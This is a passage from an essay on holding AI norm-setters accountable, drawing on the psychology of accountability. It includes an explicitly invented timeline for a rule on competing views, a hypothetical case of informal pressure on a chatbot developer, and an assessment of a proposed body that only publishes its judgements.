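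In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw compared accountability for process with accountability for results. They gave people a business investment to manage and then told them it was going badly. People who expected to be judged on how they made their decisions were less inclined to keep putting money into the failing investment than people who expected to be judged on the outcome. People judged on results have a reason to defend their first decision, because admitting a mistake counts against them.

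In a 1999 review of this research, Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think harder and more self-critically. Accountability works best when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and process and whose views they do not know. People who know what the audience prefers often conform to it, and people who are held accountable after a decision often make excuses.

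Mark Seidenfeld, a law professor, applied this psychology to American agencies in *The Psychology of Accountability and Political Review of Agency Rules* (2001) and to courts in an article the next year. Judges who demand good reasons are close to the ideal audience, because an agency usually does not know which judges will hear a case and the judges mostly ask how it reached its decision. A congressional committee is often the opposite, since its members' preferences are well known and they care about the result. On this reasoning, a mix of reviews can improve decisions if careful scrutiny of process balances political pressure and no single reviewer is so powerful that the agency thinks only about pleasing it. More political reviewers with known demands would not have the same effect.

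This explains why process accountability suits AI behaviour norms. A regulator that knows most of the committee opposes assisted dying can easily avoid trouble by giving opponents' arguments a little more prominence. If it does not know whether its reviewer will be religious or secular, or for or against the rule, its safest approach is to have good evidence, answer the best objections on each side and apply the same standard to every question.

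Legislatures can create this uncertainty deliberately. The audit office could keep a list of about 30 qualified people with varied politics, including statisticians, lawyers and ethicists, and choose three by lot to review each norm. It should draw them after the regulator has published its reasons, but tell the regulator from the start that a review will happen. The regulator could veto a reviewer for a financial conflict of interest, but not for their opinions.

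The experiments are a limited guide to regulators because they mostly involved individuals doing short tasks, whereas officials work in groups, with lawyers, for years. Careful thinking also does not guarantee a good decision, and Koop and Hanretty found no benefit from formal accountability to politicians among competition authorities.

### Four years of the competing-views rule

The calendar below applies this to the rule on competing views. Its dates and findings are invented. In this example, a European legislature created the five-member AI norms body in 2027, and the rule lasts two years from 1 April 2029 unless the regulator renews it.

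| Date | Who acts | Evidence passed on | Failure it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to April 2028 | Auditors test current models, and large developers start keeping records | Baseline answers and saved models | A rule for a problem nobody has measured |
| May to August 2028 | The regulator publishes a draft, takes comments and tries it with three developers; the committee may question it | Comments, trial results and rejected alternatives | False balance on climate change |
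| January 2029 | The five members vote and publish their reasons | The rule's purpose, definitions, test data and a dissent | A value choice presented as a fact |
| March to December 2029 | A developer sues, and a court rules | A judgment on how the regulator excluded "settled facts" | Unfair procedure or weak evidence |
| January to March 2030 | The regulator consults again on the exclusion | A corrected text and new reasons | The error that the court found |
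| April to September 2030 | Three reviewers chosen by lot work with the auditors on the first full year | Changes in answers and in users' understanding | A rule that works only on paper |
| October to December 2030 | The committee holds a hearing, and the regulator replies in writing | A public transcript and dated commitments | Findings that the regulator would rather ignore |
| January to March 2031 | The regulator tests new models, consults and votes on renewal | New reasons and any dissents | Renewal out of habit |
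| October 2031 | Auditors check what the regulator did | A follow-up report for the legislature | Broken promises |

Each stage depends on what an earlier one published. The statement of reasons from January 2029 gives the rule's purpose as helping people understand contested questions, so the auditors in 2030 can test whether it does. Without a stated purpose, they would probably count the views in each answer and report success.

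They also run an experiment with volunteers and find that the rule has not improved people's understanding of the assisted dying debate. Many volunteers stopped reading halfway through the longer answers, as the member who dissented in 2029 had predicted.

The court annuls only the exclusion of settled facts, because nobody had been able to comment on it, and leaves it in force until the regulator has consulted again. The corrected text is in place by the time the auditors start work, but they have to report their results on climate change separately because the first year's answers followed the old text.

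The committee has better material than transcripts for its hearing in October 2030. It can ask why the regulator did not test how far people read, and what the regulator will do about answers that supporters of assisted dying find much fairer than opponents do. If someone asks the regulator to change how a particular developer's model treats the governing party, the chair can rule the request out of order, but it will be on the public record either way.

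In March 2031 the regulator's members can realistically let the rule lapse, renew it unchanged and explain why the audit was wrong, or change it. Suppose they vote three to two to let chatbots give a short answer first, provided that users can easily ask for the competing views. The two dissenting members would have let the rule lapse.

The legislature does not vote on the rule during these four years. In 2039, about 12 years after creating the regulator, it votes on whether to renew it. By then, legislators have the audits, judgments and hearing transcripts from several norms.

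The calendar's weakness is that it leaves no room for delay. The rule's 24 months consist of a year of use, six months of audit, three months for the hearing and reply, and three months for the renewal. If a court suspended the rule for six months, the auditors would have only half a year of answers to examine before the regulator had to decide. The statute could allow a single extension of up to six months in such a case, with published reasons. The extension should be limited to such cases because a regulator that could extend the rule whenever it was busy would soon make it permanent.

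By September 2030, developers will probably have replaced every model that was new in April 2029, so the auditors need to test each major version as it appears. Even then, the public waits 15 months from the start of work until the rule has its first effect. That wait is reasonable for a norm on assisted dying, but a simple duty to disclose that a chatbot is a machine should not need all nine steps.

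### A phone call that nobody reviews

Suppose that in June 2029 a senior official at the regulator phones a developer's head of public policy about something else. At the end of the call he mentions that the company's chatbot seems rather harsh about a minister's expenses scandal. He does not ask the company to change anything. The developer has a licence dispute with another part of the government and does not want trouble, so it adds a sentence to the system prompt telling the model to be cautious about allegations against public officials. Millions of users now get vaguer answers about the scandal.

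None of the tools in the calendar is likely to catch this. The regulator has issued no norm, so it has nothing to justify publicly or renew. A court would need a claimant, and neither the developer nor a user is likely to bring a case. The auditors have full access to the regulator's files, but nobody wrote the call down, and the auditors' test questions cover assisted dying and climate change, not the scandal. The committee could ask about the scandal, but the minister's party holds the majority and the opposition does not know that the call happened.

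The act is also hard to call misconduct, because the official may sincerely have thought the answers were unfair, and officials have to be able to talk to the companies they regulate. Developers can even make such a change without a call, if they guess what the government would like.

Auditors could improve their chances by testing questions outside the regulator's norms, especially about ministers, opposition leaders and the regulator itself. A sudden change in answers about one minister would give them a reason to inspect the system prompt. Both sides could also be required to record every conversation about a model's answers, so that auditors can compare the two logs. A call would then be missing from the record only if both sides forgot or hid it. In this case both have a motive to leave it out, so only an employee who is willing to report it, and is legally protected from retaliation,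 could reveal it.

### A body that can only publish

In *Who Can Say No?* (October 2026), Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues worry that AI companies are improving their systems faster than anyone can check them. They propose that companies answer three questions in public: who inside the organisation can stop a dangerous decision, who outside it checks such decisions, and what happens when AI builds new AI too fast for people to review. The proposal would give the questioner no other power.

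A small independent body, which does not yet exist, would judge the answers. An acceptable answer must name a responsible person and give a date and a number that outsiders can measure. It must also describe a previously used or tested power to stop the system, or state that nobody has used or tested one. The body would publish each answer with its judgement and reasons, and update them every six months. It would not inspect models, certify safety or judge what values a system has.

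The proposal contains small-scale versions of several common accountability tools. The company sees the judgement before it is published, and its response appears unedited alongside. The body must publish its own mistakes every year and dissolve if no company or investment fund has taken part after two years. This sunset is stricter than most set by legislatures because it takes effect without a vote. However, nobody outside the body can remove its five to seven members, who serve three-year terms and can dismiss one another by majority. The body also faces no legislative hearings or outside audits.

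These gaps matter less than they would for a regulator, because a body that can only publish does little damage when it is wrong. A private body in the United States would also avoid the constitutional objections that a federal norm on competing views would face. But companies can ignore such a body. Rosenbacke and colleagues rely on investors and customers to punish companies that do not answer, and predict that much of what companies publish will be fluent and impossible to check. Three of the authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of review, so they have a stake in the idea.

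Funding is another difficulty, because the companies and funds that the body judges would pay for it. No contributor could supply more than 20% of the budget, so the body would need at least five contributors, and several could leave after harsh judgements. Two years of funding agreed in advance would protect its first judgements better than its later ones.

Such a body could be useful alongside an AI norms body but would be a poor substitute for one. It could establish who decided how a chatbot discusses assisted dying, but not whether the answers help anyone. Its questions are meant for regulators as well as companies, so it could ask both sides how often an official had commented on a model's answers in the past six months, and how often the developer had changed something afterwards. The developer that took the phone call would have to admit to one change, refuse to answer or lie.

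A frightened developer might well refuse to answer. A legislature could make answering the question compulsory and a knowingly false answer an offence, as the Irish act does for evidence given to its adjudicators.
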